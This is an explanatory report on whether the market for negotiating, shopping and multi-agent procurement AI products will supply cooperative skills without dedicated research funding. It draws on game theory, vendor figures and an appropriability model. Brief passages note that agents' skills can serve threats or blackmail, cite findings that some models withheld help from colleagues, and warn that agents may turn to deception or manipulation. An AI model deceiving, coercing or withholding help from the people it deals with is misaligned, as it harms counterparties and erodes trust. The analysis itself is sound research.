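# Does commercial demand for AI agents that deal with each other supply cooperative competence without dedicated research?

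## What is cooperative competence, and what would it mean for a market to supply it?

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that acts for someone. It writes messages, places orders, edits files and chooses its next step without asking. Companies now sell agents that negotiate, shop and work in teams, often dealing with other agents. Such an agent has to notice which arrangements would suit both sides, give the other side reason to believe it, and do what it agreed to do. Customers may pay for these skills as part of the product, but some of the skills may need dedicated funding, in which case charities and governments need to know which ones.

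The sale of a used bicycle shows most of what this section needs to define. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic set up a small market in which agents running on its Claude models traded employees' belongings, and Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reproduces some of the haggling. An agent looking for a bicycle announced that it had up to $100 to spend, which a human haggler would have kept quiet, and that it might add some paintings and Halloween decorations. Another agent offered a folding bike for $75. The bike was about ten years old, and its tyres and latch needed work. The buyer's agent countered with $55, the seller's agent proposed $65, and they agreed on that price without a human stepping in.

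Each of the two employees is a *principal*, the person or organisation an agent acts for. To the buyer, the seller and the seller's agent are both *counterparties*. A *third party* is anyone the deal affects who has neither an agent nor a say in it, such as a pedestrian the rider hits because the latch gives way in traffic. The haggling was a *mixed-motive interaction*, meaning that the parties' interests partly agreed and partly conflicted. Both wanted a sale, but at different prices.

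Suppose the seller would have accepted as little as $30 for the bike and the buyer valued it at the full $100. Any sale then creates $70 of value, and the price only divides it. At $65, each side gains $35. In another run of the market, with a weaker model acting for the seller, the same bike sold for $38, which would leave the seller $8 and the buyer $62. The stronger model was better at *claiming value*, which means taking a larger share of the total gain. *Creating value* means making that total larger. Adding one of those paintings to the deal would have done this if the seller had liked it and the buyer had been glad to get rid of it.

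*Cooperative competence* means the skills that let an agent reach outcomes that leave the parties jointly better off. The term comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out cooperation as its own research field within AI. By this definition, the $65 sale and the $38 sale are equally good. "Jointly better off" can mean strictly that someone gains and nobody loses, or more loosely that the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. The two readings agree in the bicycle sale, but they differ when an agreement leaves one side worse off and the winners could compensate it but don't.

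Opportunities of this kind are common. There are 144 games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four results from best to worst, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Chess and poker, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, are exceptions, though AI researchers gave them much of their attention.

Cooperative competence also has to extend beyond one familiar partner. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, count an agent as cooperatively intelligent only if it finds mutual gains across many settings and many kinds of partner. They test agents both in a majority that has to withstand a few uncooperative newcomers and as lone visitors that have to learn the local customs. There is no settled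 formal definition. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, refers to the skills required for promoting cooperation and says that further research has to specify what they are.

### Four groups of capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues sort these skills into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and they illustrate each with self-driving cars.

*Understanding* is the ability to predict what others will do, often by working out what they want and believe. A car drives better if it can tell that a pedestrian hurrying along while looking at a phone has not seen it. *Communication* is passing on information in a form that the other side can use and believe. A car that spots debris on the road has to warn the vehicles behind it, including those from other manufacturers.

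Two agents can understand a situation perfectly and still need to talk. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters earn 1 each if both go after the stag. A hunter who settles for a hare earns 0 whatever the other does, and one who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. Even when both know this, going for the stag is the better choice only if the chance that the other hunter will do so is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. Two hunters who would both prefer the stag can therefore end up with hares. They can avoid this if one says he will go for the stag and the other believes him, because he then does best by keeping his word.

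Talk stops working when the parties gain by going back on their word. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use (yours first, then the other player's):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **You defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each player earns half a point more by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get nothing, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating. They lack *commitment*, a way to bind themselves to a future action so that the other side believes they will take it. If you can commit to cooperating if and only if the other player does, that player gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so cooperating becomes the better choice. Similarly, a driver might make room for someone who wants to cross several lanes, but only if that person can commit to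 moving on rather than staying in front.

*Institutions* are the conventions, norms and formal rules around the players, such as which side of the road to drive on or what it costs to enter a city at rush hour. They can change the game itself. For example, suppose an arrangement keeps bringing the same two players back together, and one of them plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. With the payoffs above, the other player does better by cooperating if the chance of another round exceeds one in three. Institutions are only partly a matter of skill. An agent can be good at following a norm or proposing a rule, but much of what makes an institution work lies outside any agent and doesn't come with buying one, just as congestion pricing doesn't come with buying a car.

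### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

An agent can have the capabilities in all four groups and still behave badly. Whatever makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. For example, if a car can commit itself to driving straight through a junction, others will give way. Understanding what a counterparty fears is as useful for blackmail as for making a fair offer.

For this reason the field separates *capability*, what an agent can do, from *propensity*, what it tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists 27 properties that could help predict how interactions between agents turn out, in five clusters: basic motives, modelling oneself and others, communication and commitments, norms, and strategy. Trustworthiness is in the same cluster as coerciveness and deception, and the Foundation states that it does not claim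 the listed properties are desirable. The paper describes trustworthiness as a propensity, whether an agent *does* keep its commitments "even at a cost", but describes coerciveness and deception as capabilities, whether an agent *can* threaten or mislead. An agent that can deceive well may never do so, and one that doesn't understand deception will probably be bad at detecting it in others.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) measured the ability and the willingness to cooperate separately. They put ten copies of a model into a simulated workplace where each task needed information that other copies held. Agents lost nothing by sharing information, and all were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. In one version, software granted every request, so agents only had to ask for the right information and submit finished work. In another, software made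 all the requests, to test whether agents would answer them. OpenAI's o3 reached 95% of the best possible result when it only had to ask and 15% when it had to answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26% and 86%, so it seems to have been willing to help but unable to do the work well.

OpenAI's smaller o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version of the game but scored only 17% when software made the requests, so that condition may partly measure how well a model handles a flood of messages. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the experiment suggests that the ability to cooperate and the willingness to do so should be measured separately, and a market might pay for either without the other.

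An agent with a strong propensity to help may not succeed commercially. In the table above, an agent that always cooperates loses half a point every time it meets a defector. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* tells grant applicants that hardly anyone would deploy an altruistic agent that others can exploit. The Foundation wants agents that reach mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present, which requires much more than a willingness to help.

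### Three routes by which a skill can arrive

Cooperative skills can come from the general improvement of models. Developers train each generation to reason better and to work for longer without help, and a model that reasons better may also understand its counterparty better, though nobody aimed for that. Researchers disagree about how far this goes. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents did much worse together than one agent given the same total workload, and calls it an open question whether individual ability carries over to cooperation. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that models with strong solo results could fail badly at simple teamwork, and argues that developers must design for collaboration from the start. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) relays a warning from OpenAI researchers that agents in multi-agent training easily settle into working independently and stop dividing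 the labour.

Skills can also come from *product development that customers pay for*. A firm that sells a purchasing agent loses business when the agent fails to close good deals, so it records these failures and trains or reprograms the agent until they stop.

The remaining route is *dedicated research*, which is work funded to improve cooperation rather than to sell a product. One example is the Cooperative AI Foundation's grant to Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, for work on ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce. Another is the Concordia Contest, which Smith and colleagues ran with sponsorship from the Foundation and Google DeepMind. Research counts as dedicated because of what its funding is for, regardless of who employs the researchers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, for example, was written mostly by people who worked at DeepMind.

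Suppose a company releases a purchasing agent that reliably finds deals both sides like. Its underlying model may be more capable than last year's. The company may have spent months fixing failed negotiations because customers were cancelling. Or its engineers may have read about a training method that a grant had paid for, and copied it. A buyer could not tell from the agent's transcripts which of these happened, and the most likely explanation is a mixture. Models learn from published text, which the Foundation expects to include the classic cooperation games, so even "general" improvement draws partly on old research on cooperation.

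Experiments can separate the routes to some extent. In the Concordia Contest, every team had to use the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and could change only the scaffolding, the code around the model that stores its memories and prepares its input. Differences between entries therefore came from the teams' designs. There were 25 teams, and only five agents did clearly better than the baseline agent in scenarios they had not seen. Several entrants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the practice. So deliberate design helped a little, on a small model in 2024. A contest with a fixed model can't show whether a stronger model would have made the designers' work unnecessary.

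The bicycle that sold for $65 or $38 is the reverse case. The principals and the item stayed the same while the seller's model changed, so the model presumably made the difference, at least for this one bicycle. But a stronger model differs from a weaker one in everything its developer put into it, which may include practice at bargaining.

Here, a market supplies a skill if the money customers pay for agents that deal with other agents causes someone to build that skill, and would do so even without dedicated research. It isn't enough that skilled agents are on sale.

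### Neglectedness

Funders have their own reason to care about the routes. The Cooperative AI Foundation weighs possible projects by importance, tractability and neglectedness. To judge neglectedness, it asks, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" If several groups are already racing to solve a problem, the Foundation sees less reason to join in, since the result will probably come without its support. *Neglectedness* therefore means how unlikely useful work is to be done soon without extra funding.

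The value of a grant to develop a skill can depend heavily on how likely companies are to produce that skill without it. Suppose the skill would be worth 100 units to society. If companies have a 90% chance of producing it in time anyway, even a grant that makes success certain adds only 10 units of expected value. If their chance is 20%, the same grant adds 80.

For this purpose, a funder needn't care whether the skill would come from general improvement or from product development, since either would make the grant less useful. But timing matters. Dafoe and colleagues argue that early work on cooperation is more valuable because established conventions and protocols are hard to replace, so a skill that companies develop only after millions of agents have adopted bad ones may come too late.

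The optimistic answer is that agents that misread their counterparties, wreck good deals or break promises lose customers, so the companies selling them will fix these faults, and better general models will fix many of them without targeted work. If so, most money given to cooperation research would pay for progress that was about to happen anyway.

The sceptical answer is that customers pay for what an agent does for them. *Cooperative Agents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's material for students, says that most people and companies would choose an assistant that protects their interests over one that always puts the common good first. On this view, skills that mainly benefit counterparties or third parties, or whose value lies in preventing a rare conflict, will come late or not at all unless someone deliberately funds them.

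## What are companies already buying and building for agents that deal with other agents?

By late 2026, companies were selling agents that negotiate with a firm's suppliers, agents that shop or sell for consumers, and teams of agents that divide up one customer's work. Most of these rarely deal with an agent that acts for someone else. The bicycle sale was an example of *two-sided automation*, because both the buyer and the seller had an agent. Automation is *one-sided* when an agent deals with a person or with an ordinary web shop with fixed prices. The difference matters because companies fix the failures they see, and an agent that mostly exchanges messages with human sales managers will fail in different ways from one that haggles with other agents.

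### Negotiating with suppliers

Large companies have more suppliers than their staff can negotiate with. Walmart has over 100,000, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues) reports that hiring more buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it gained. Pactum sells software that negotiates with such suppliers.

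*This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) describes how Pactum's negotiation software works. Pactum's staff first ask the customer what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality, which trade-offs it would accept, and which limits it will not cross. The software then opens a chat with each supplier and asks questions to learn the supplier's preferences. It looks for the terms that are worth most to the customer and still leave the supplier reasonably satisfied.

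Pactum also runs campaigns, in which the customer sets one request and its limits, and agents send it to hundreds or thousands of suppliers at once. In an illustration on Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach*, the agent asks for a 2% year-end discount, the supplier offers 1.5%, and the agent accepts because that is within the buyer's range. Anything outside the range goes to the customer's staff. Companies differ in how much they let such systems decide. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that a person approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk, while Walmart lets AI settle terms for some frequently bought, low-margin goods without approval.

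In 2021 Pactum offered two price plans for its negotiation software. One cost $120,000 a year for three years plus 25% of the customer's first-year gains, less the licence fee already paid that year. The other cost $120,000 a year plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. These prices may well have changed, but they show that customers were buying either their own gain or a closed deal. Under the first plan, Pactum earned as much from a dollar taken out of a supplier's profit as from a dollar of newly created value.

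The buyer often gains more time to pay. Using Pactum, Walmart reached agreements with 68% of the suppliers it approached and lengthened payment terms by 35 days on average, according to Pactum figures repeated in Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement* (2026). (Activant is an investor in Arkestro, another company in this market.) A supplier that sells Walmart $100,000 of goods a year and accepts such an extension will have about $9,600 more tied up in unpaid invoices at any time. Walmart can presumably borrow more cheaply than a small supplier, so the delay alone probably costs the supplier slightly more than it saves Walmart. It can still be part of a good deal if the supplier gets something in return. In another of Pactum's illustrations, a supplier agrees to wait 75 days for payment instead of 30, and the buyer promises to invite it to bid on every future contract.

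Pactum says that its campaign agents have run more than 50,000 negotiations for more than 50 companies and won over $21 million in discounts. That averages about $420 per negotiation, less than Pactum's lowest success fee in 2021. Either longer payment terms make up much of the benefit, or Pactum now charges less. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* also advertises $55 billion of customer spending "under management", but that figure doesn't measure how much the agents have negotiated. The figures for Honeywell, an industrial manufacturer, are more specific, with over 2,500 negotiations covering nearly $500 million of spending.

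Competing products differ in how much of the bargaining they leave to people. Arkestro's *The Science of Predictive Procurement* describes software that recommends a price so that the buyer can make the first offer. The Information reports that an agent from the startup Zip reads the contracts of Cribl, a data management company, looks for places where Cribl may be overpaying, and drafts emails asking for lower prices. Globality's agents message suppliers, answer their offers, and negotiate price and terms without waiting for approval, according to the company's *Truly autonomous sourcing*. The latest version of Globality's product, launched in September 2026, runs a purchase from the first request to the choice of supplier.

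Some of the money in this market also goes to data on how people bargain, which companies can use to improve their negotiating agents. In June 2026 the procurement company Vertice (2026) announced that it had bought Vendr, a specialist in software prices. The combined data cover 250,000 negotiated contracts and include records of people negotiating with each other. Vertice says the data will extend its lead in autonomous negotiation.

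### Shopping and selling for consumers

The most prominent consumer product of autumn 2026 was Muse, an agent Meta released in September. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026) describes how users give Muse their card numbers and home addresses, and it books flights, reserves tables and buys things for them. In October Walmart opened a gateway through which Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can search its products and place orders.

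To use it, a customer authorises a particular agent in their Walmart account. They can cap its spending at $50, $100 or $200, or ask to approve every order, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). The agent then searches the catalogue and completes the purchase without seeing the customer's card details. Walmart lists the agent's purchases separately from the customer's own, and the customer can withdraw its access at any time. Walmart planned to introduce these account settings in November.

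A shopping agent has to find the right product, use the shop's system correctly and stay within its limits. It is dealing with a catalogue, so it could become excellent at these tasks without learning to work out what another party wants, and still be a poor negotiator.

Shoppers pay for the goods but don't need a paid Walmart membership to use its agent tools, according to KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. How the agent's developer will earn money is less settled, but one possibility is a commission from the shop. In a survey by PYMNTS's research arm, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents, though this doesn't show that developers already earn such fees. If commissions do become normal, the user's counterparty will pay the developer for each completed sale, so a shopper might wonder whether the agent would recommend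 buying nothing.

Adoption is hard to judge. The security company HUMAN found that Muse accounted for 72% of daily requests from AI agents, and that 84% of Muse's requests went to product and search pages. These figures count page visits, so they don't measure how often agents buy. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Bain, cited by Activant and conducted before Muse existed, 10% of US consumers had let AI buy something for them.

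Other consumer products do haggle, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) mentions two from China. Accio, from the e-commerce group Alibaba, equips agents to find suppliers and negotiate their prices, and FishBargain bargains for individual sellers on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace. The paper gives no user numbers for either. FishBargain is closer to the bicycle sale than anything at Walmart is, although the buyer may well be a person rather than another agent.

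Merchants are also installing their own agents. PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) describes tools that put a shopping agent on a merchant's website, partly so that shoppers talk to the merchant instead of an outside chatbot. A customer's agent could in principle talk to the merchant's agent, but merchants are buying these tools to keep human visitors.

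### Shops that shut agents out

Amazon has blocked Muse. It told users who tried to buy through Muse that an unauthorised AI agent violates its conditions of use. Amazon sells through its own shopping agents, and Mousicos suggests this may be why it blocked Muse. Users also had trouble with Muse at Delta Air Lines, Yelp, eBay and Pizza Hut.

Amazon had already sued the AI company Perplexity over the same issue, after demanding in late 2025 that it stop sending a shopping agent to Amazon's site. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026. According to Activant, Amazon argued that an agent that shops while logged in as a customer removes the browsing, recommendations and impulse buys that its shop is designed to produce. A sale that suits the shopper and the agent's developer may therefore suit the shop much less, even when the shop receives the full price.

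Activant attributes the contrast with Walmart to market power. Amazon has about 40% of US e-commerce and is large enough to turn agents away, whereas Walmart's customers could easily shop elsewhere. This is plausible, but Amazon's wish to protect its own agents would explain the block just as well. Either way, making Muse better at cooperation wouldn't give it access to Amazon's store. Meta would need Amazon's permission or a court ruling.

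The hardware chain Home Depot has taken a middle course. It will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, and it was discussing with Meta how Muse should do this. This gives developers a commercial reason to build agents that are open about whom they represent, which is one cooperative habit. Companies are also writing technical protocols for identity and payment to deal with parts of a separate problem, whether agents keep their promises.

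### Teams of agents sold to one customer

Fairmarkit (2026), which sells purchasing software, offers a team of agents called KIT. When a factory employee requests conveyor parts, for example, the intake agent asks questions until the request is complete. A second agent turns the request into a formal request for bids, chooses a format such as an auction, and combines it with similar requests. The supplier agent searches a list of 2.7 million suppliers for those that fit and are likely to reply. The evaluation agent then compares the bids, including costs beyond the purchase price. The team can run the whole process for routine purchases without human intervention, but managers decide about risks, relationships and trade-offs when a purchase is complex.

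These agents all have the same principal, so none of them gains by misleading another. Their main problem is passing on the right information at the right moment. Fairmarkit also designs all of them, so it can fix the format of each handover in advance. An agent from another company, protecting another customer's interests, would be much harder to cooperate with. This kind of product therefore gives its developer reason to improve understanding and communication among its own agents, but very little reason to work on commitment.

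The evidence of use is thin. When Fairmarkit announced the product in spring 2026, it was in private beta, open only to selected customers. Fairmarkit named Emirates Flight Catering, which had cut the time a purchase takes by 85%, and Boeing, which had saved 115,000 hours a year. But the only agent it says either company used is the one that writes requests for bids, and Boeing's saving comes from Fairmarkit's software as a whole. Neither number measures how well several agents work together.

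Fairmarkit's announcement gives no price. Vendors generally sell individual agents for a one-time fee or a subscription, according to BCG's *Rethinking B2B Software Pricing in the Era of AI*. The largest software companies bundle theirs. Activant reports that Oracle added purchasing agents to its business software at no extra cost, and that in May 2026 SAP presented a suite that coordinates more than 200 specialised agents. Customers who buy a bundle don't pay separately for the agents to work well together, but the vendor can still lose money if a customer notices that they don't and cancels.

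### How often is there an agent on both sides?

The best count comes from Keelvar, an Irish company whose software runs competitive purchasing for large firms. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* (Holland, 2026), by Keelvar's founder, reports that buyers' agents run 90% of the purchasing rounds on the company's platform. Suppliers' agents first took part in December 2025, in 74 rounds. In July 2026 they took part in 1,420, about 8% of that month's total. July's count was unusually high, nearly three times June's, and the three-month average was 668.

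The vendor reported these numbers itself, and the process they count is much simpler than haggling. A supplier enters its pricing rules once, for example a base freight rate with surcharges and volume discounts. When a request arrives, the supplier's agent calculates a price and submits it. The buyer's agent replies with feedback, such as how the bid ranks, and the supplier's agent can bid again. Holland writes that in such categories pricing is "a computation, not a judgment call". Keelvar also counts a round as two-sided even if only one supplier bids through an agent and people submit the other bids.

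This works best for freight, parcels, packaging and spare parts, where similar requests arrive often and at short notice. An agent that answers at two in the morning can win an order that a human salesperson would miss, so suppliers pay for speed and accurate prices. Keelvar's platform sets the format of bids and who may answer whom, so the agents have little need to guess each other's intentions or invent a trade that nobody had proposed. Holland argues that once both sides use machines, the rules of the process matter far more than the negotiator's skill. Keelvar sells such rules, so it has an interest in this claim, but the argument fits the distinction between an agent's own abilities and the institutions around it.

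Elsewhere, negotiation with agents on both sides is still rare. The chatbot that Van Hoek and colleagues describe at Walmart negotiates with human suppliers. Pactum's advertising also implies that the suppliers are people, since it reports that 82% of those in a Walmart campaign preferred its agent to a human. In freight, the startup HappyRobot sells agents that negotiate rates by telephone, a channel built for people. Activant, which invests in this market and expects it to grow, writes that the missing product is an agent for the seller that answers a buyer's agent with a counteroffer. Business Leader's *Agentic commerce* reports that the futurologist Magnus Lindkvist, speaking at a Mastercard event in September 2026, was enthusiastic about agents that haggle for businesses but saw only "a mild interest" among the companies he works with.

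Keelvar predicts that more than half of the purchasing rounds on its platform will have agents on both sides by the end of 2027, though this is a seller's forecast about its own product. Even if it comes true, most of those agents could still apply price formulas on a platform that one company controls. Suppliers would need some further reason to pay for an agent that can negotiate without such a platform.

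## Why would buyers pay for some cooperative skills and not for others?

A company that sells negotiating agents will develop a skill if it expects to earn back what the skill costs. Let B(own) be the benefit to the company's own customers, *a* the share of that benefit that the company can turn into revenue, and C the cost of developing the skill. The company funds the skill if

*a* × B(own) > C.

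Society as a whole gains if

B(own) + B(counterparties) + B(third parties) + B(imitators) > C,

where B(imitators) is the benefit that arises when other developers copy the skill. Some of these terms can be negative. In the three-player negotiations that *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studies, for example, one player's use of AI changes the offers open to the others and how well they do.

A company that develops a cooperative skill can't charge its customers for everything they gain from it, and it usually can't charge anyone else at all. *Appropriability* is the share of a skill's total benefit that its developer can turn into revenue. If a skill brings customers $10 million and everyone else another $10 million, a company that captures 30% of its customers' benefit (*a* = 0.3) earns $3 million of the $20 million total, so appropriability is 15%.

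An *a* of about 0.3 isn't unrealistic, since Pactum offered in 2021 to take 25% of a customer's first-year gains, but it may not last. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that human agents earn high fees in adversarial deals partly because the best ones are scarce, whereas a developer can copy software at almost no cost. Prices could stay high if agents bargain better with more computing power, because customers would then buy more of it when more is at stake. Otherwise agents may become free and funded by advertising, or come bundled with phones and delivery services.

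### An old argument about research

Economists first worked this out for scientific research. In 1959 Richard Nelson argued that a basic discovery is often most useful to someone other than the firm that paid for it, so firms that weigh only their own profit will do too little basic research. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow gave three reasons why a market economy underinvests in research generally. Research is risky, and firms can't fully insure against failure, since a researcher who gets paid either way has less reason to succeed. Research results can serve any number of users at no further cost, so charging for them keeps some users away. And the inventor captures only part of the value, because using knowledge reveals it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. For example, if someone discovers that a certain metal resists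 heat, another inventor can build on that discovery by testing related metals, but Arrow thought no workable patent law could make the second inventor pay the first for the idea.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose output mainly helps other researchers. In cooperative AI, a general way to measure whether agents keep promises would be closer to basic research than a fix for one company's purchasing agent is.

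In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of his old paper but found its focus on market failure too narrow, because showing that markets do something badly doesn't explain why universities do it well. He had also come to think that firms often can't put probabilities on the results of research, because nobody has imagined the path the research will take. If so, B(own) is often little more than a guess.

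Firms do pay for some basic research. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises the economist Nathan Rosenberg's explanation. Doing such research can be the best way to keep up with a research community, and it can show that a firm is competent in unusual markets, such as those where the government is the only buyer. DeepMind, which played a large part in founding cooperative AI, could have had similar motives. The theory therefore predicts too little research rather than none.

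### Three skills with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A vendor's agents conduct 10 million negotiations a year, the vendor captures 30% of its customers' gains, and each of three skills would cost $2 million to develop. For simplicity, the example assumes that nobody copies the skills.

One skill helps the agents find terms that both sides prefer to walking away, so they close 5% more deals, or 500,000 extra. If each extra deal is worth $40 to the two sides together, the total gain is $20 million, and the vendor's customers get half. The vendor earns 30% of that $10 million, or $3 million, so it funds the skill.

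Another skill moves the price by $3 in the customer's favour in every negotiation. Customers gain $30 million, all of it from their counterparties. The vendor earns $9 million from a skill that creates no value overall.

The last skill prevents a breakdown that happens once in a million negotiations and costs $5 million each time. For instance, two agents might retaliate against each other until a shared delivery system stops working. Preventing ten of these a year saves $50 million. But the negotiating parties bear only 10% of the damage, and the customer bears half of that, or $2.5 million. The vendor would earn $0.75 million, so it doesn't fund the skill.

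| Skill | Customers gain | Counterparties gain | Third parties gain | Vendor earns | Society gains, after the $2m cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing more deals | $10m | $10m | $0 | $3m | $18m |
| Moving the price | $30m | −$30m | $0 | $9m | −$2m |
| Preventing breakdowns | $2.5m | $2.5m | $45m | $0.75m | $48m |

In this example the vendor has the most reason to develop the skill that does society no good and the least reason to develop the most valuable one. The numbers could easily have been different, but they help to show that rarity alone wouldn't stop the vendor from developing the most valuable skill. If the parties bore the whole $50 million between them, the customer's half would be worth $7.5 million to the vendor, enough to fund the work.

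Cost matters just as much. A vendor that could prevent the breakdowns for $500,000 would do so even though most of the benefit went to others. Some failures to cooperate may cost about that little to fix. In Yadav et al.'s simulated workplace, models that understood the task but didn't help their colleagues responded to tiny incentives for helping. If a skill comes with general improvements to the model, the vendor pays almost nothing for it.

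The price-moving skill can also lead to an arms race. If the counterparties' vendor develops it too, the price returns to its old level and the two vendors have spent $4 million between them. Neither side can safely stop, because the one that stops loses $3 per deal. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite early evidence that more capable assistants win better deals for their users. They think this could lead to "high-frequency negotiation", in which users want their agents to bargain ever faster, as trading firms already do with their algorithms. They also suggest that the extra computation could help the agents find agreements that suit everyone, so some of the effort might not be wasted.

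In a real product, the skills of creating value and claiming it overlap, because understanding a counterparty helps an agent do both. A customer who pays for a tougher bargainer may therefore also get an agent that is somewhat better at creating value, without intending to.

### Benefits that arrive late or that nobody sees

A commitment method, such as a contract that two agents can sign and an outside authority will enforce, is worth little until other agents recognise it. In the invented example, suppose such a method gains the customer $10 in every negotiation where the counterparty's agent accepts it. The vendor earns $30 million a year if all of them accept it, but only $300,000 if 1% do. The method pays for itself only once about 7% of counterparties accept it, so vendors face a Stag Hunt of their own, in which each would rather wait for others to start. A vendor could speed up adoption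 by giving the method away, but then its rivals could offer it too, and *a* would fall.

This may be part of why *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found so little earlier work on contracts that language-model agents negotiate and carry out themselves. The paper also warns that agents may turn to deception or manipulation when they can't make believable commitments, so slow adoption could do more harm than losing a few deals.

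Customers may also be unable to tell a good agent from a mediocre one, and some experiments suggest they often can't. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* describes a user who is happy with the price an agent got but can't see whether it was the best offer. The company has no incentive to show them. Arrow noticed a similar problem with information, whose value a buyer can't know until they have it.

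Comparing agents properly takes a lot of trials. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten models play five kinds of strategic game against each other. Luck affected the results so much that further runs kept revealing differences between models until about 150 repetitions. Walmart, with its 100,000 suppliers, can run a trial like that, but someone selling a house can't. Model size is also a poor guide, since larger models did only slightly better overall (a correlation of 0.37). The models tested were fairly small (3 to 70 billion parameters), so the strongest commercial models might be easier to rank.

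A vendor earns money only from benefits that customers notice. If customers noticed only half of the extra deals in the invented example, closing them would bring in $1.5 million, so the vendor would drop the project. Customers can see a $3 discount on the invoice, but they can't see that a negotiation would otherwise have broken down. Vendors therefore have extra reason to work on price, especially for consumers, who can't run their own tests.

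### Choosing an agent is a game of its own

How well an agent performs also depends on which agent the other side has chosen. The models that Mammadli and colleagues tested had quite different strategies. In the Chicken Game, each player does best by daring while the other gives way, and both do badly if both dare. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds, while the smaller and larger Granite models never did. This aggression didn't help it, as it scored 70 out of 100 while the others each scored 87.

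Competing aggressively was more profitable in a game where two firms decide how much to produce. The Llama models did so and scored 40 and 49, while the Granite models, most of which held back, scored between 8 and 26. A company choosing by profit would take a Llama model for this job. Consumers would probably be glad, because they pay more when rival sellers cooperate by producing less.

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) treats the design of agents as a game. Before any agents meet, the people behind them choose models, instructions and tools, and each person's choices affect what the others gain. The likely outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Such an equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than some other set of choices would.

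In their example, two companies bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and Company 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. The payoffs, after costs, are as follows (Company 1's first):

| | Company 1: strong | Company 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 2: strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Company 2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Company 2: strong + tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
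| **Company 2: cheap + tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Whatever the other company does, Company 1 earns more with the cheap model, and Company 2 earns most with the cheap model and the tool. So they end up with 3.90 each, or 7.80 in total. If both had used strong models without the tool, both would have earned more, with 3.91 and 4.23, or 8.14 in total.

However, Company 1 gains only 0.01, and the total is highest, at 8.47, when both companies use cheap models and neither uses the tool. With cheap models, the tool adds 0.24 to what the two sides can share and costs 0.91. It also moves about 8% of the total from Company 1 to Company 2, so Company 2 ends up 0.05 better off and Company 1 loses 0.72. Most of the waste in this example therefore comes from paying to claim value, much as with the $3 price skill.

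Madmon and Tennenholtz propose *mediators*, such as a platform or regulator, that change which agents people choose. A platform that banned the tool would raise the total to 8.47, although Company 2 would get slightly less (3.85 instead of 3.90). The ban therefore meets the looser reading of "jointly better off" but not the strict one.

Mediation can also get a shared standard started. Suppose two companies must choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages. Each prefers a different one, and both lose 2 if their choices don't match. A mediator can promise a bonus of 8 to a company that picks free-form language when the other doesn't. Free-form language is then the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both pick it and the mediator never pays the bonus. If real adoption problems were this simple, a funder could get a commitment method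 accepted by promising a bonus it was able to pay but never had to. In practice, the funder would have to know the companies' payoffs fairly well.

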